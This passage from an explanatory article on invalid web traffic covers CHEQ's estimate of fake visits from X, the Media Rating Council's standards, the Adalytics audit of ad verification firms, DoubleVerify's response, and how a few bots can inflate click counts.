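Facebook sent more fake visits than X over the weekend. X's percentage of fake visits was so high largely because it sent very few real visitors, about 35,000 in three days to 15,000 clients. The calculation excludes people who read and like posts without leaving X.

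The fake share of visits from X also more than doubled within weeks. Fake visits rose from about 7,800 a day in January to 36,000 a day over the weekend, while real ones fell from about 16,700 to 11,600. The increase may have had a single source, since the weekend's 109,000 fake visits amount to about 25 a minute, which one program could easily generate. A program can also falsify the address a visit appears to come from. CHEQ's clients are not a random sample of websites, and Awful Announcing noted that the visits were a small part of overall traffic.

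CHEQ's chief executive, Guy Tytunovich, said in TheWrap's *76% of Super Bowl Traffic From Elon Musk's X* (2024) that the company's estimates were usually conservative, and that he had almost decided not to publish this one because "we've never seen anything like it". Outsiders can't test CHEQ's classification, which the company sells. If CHEQ treated visits from all the platforms alike, ordinary errors can't easily explain the wide gap between X and the others. January's 32% is the better guide to X at the time, because it covers five times as many visits and no special event. It is a share of clicks to other websites, not of likes, reposts or users.

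### Invalid traffic in advertising

Advertisers usually pay per thousand times an ad appears or per click, so they have their own rules about which traffic should count. The Media Rating Council, an American body that sets standards for measuring audiences, first issued rules on "invalid traffic" in 2015. The current version is its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), with interim changes made in 2024.

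According to PPC Land, the standard divides invalid traffic into two levels. Routine checks can catch general invalid traffic, such as known crawlers and requests from data centres known to be sources of invalid traffic. This level also includes pages that a browser loads in advance and the user never opens, so invalid traffic isn't always fraudulent or even the work of a bot. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes deeper analysis and human judgement to detect. A Media Rating Council official told the trade publication AdExchanger that companies agree less about this second level because each judges the doubtful cases somewhat differently.

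In March 2025 the research firm Adalytics published a 240-page audit of how well the ad industry detected easily identifiable bots. It examined the source code of millions of ads shown to bots between 2019 and 2025. Many of these bots openly identified themselves and ran from data centres. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the findings, suggested that such bots were easy to recognise. Advertisers had often paid verification companies, such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, to avoid bots. According to PPC Land, these companies sometimes recognised a visitor as a bot, but the ad appeared anyway.

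DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had been selective. The company said it blocks only sophisticated bots before an ad appears and removes general invalid traffic afterwards, so that the advertiser does not pay, according to Campaign Asia. If so, advertisers may not have paid for many of the ads in the audit. Adalytics examined web pages, not invoices, and AdExchanger found it unclear whether advertisers had been billed. But buyers had some reason to expect known bots to be filtered out before ads appeared, since The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform, described the tools to its customers as if they did this in real time, AdExchanger reported. The audit also can't be used to estimate what share of all ads go to bots, because it examined only ads that had gone to bots.

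DoubleVerify found sophisticated invalid traffic in 0.9% of desktop ads in North America, and in a smaller share of ads on phones. Yet when it tested a new product on advertising without its protection, AI bots made 15% of the clicks (PPC Land). The lack of protection may explain part of the gap, and so may counting clicks instead of ads shown. If an advertiser shows 1,000 ads, five to bots that always click and 995 to people, five of whom click, bots account for 0.5% of the ads shown but 50% of the clicks. The same can happen with likes and shares. Far more people see a post than respond to it, so a few bots that always respond can produce a large part of the count.
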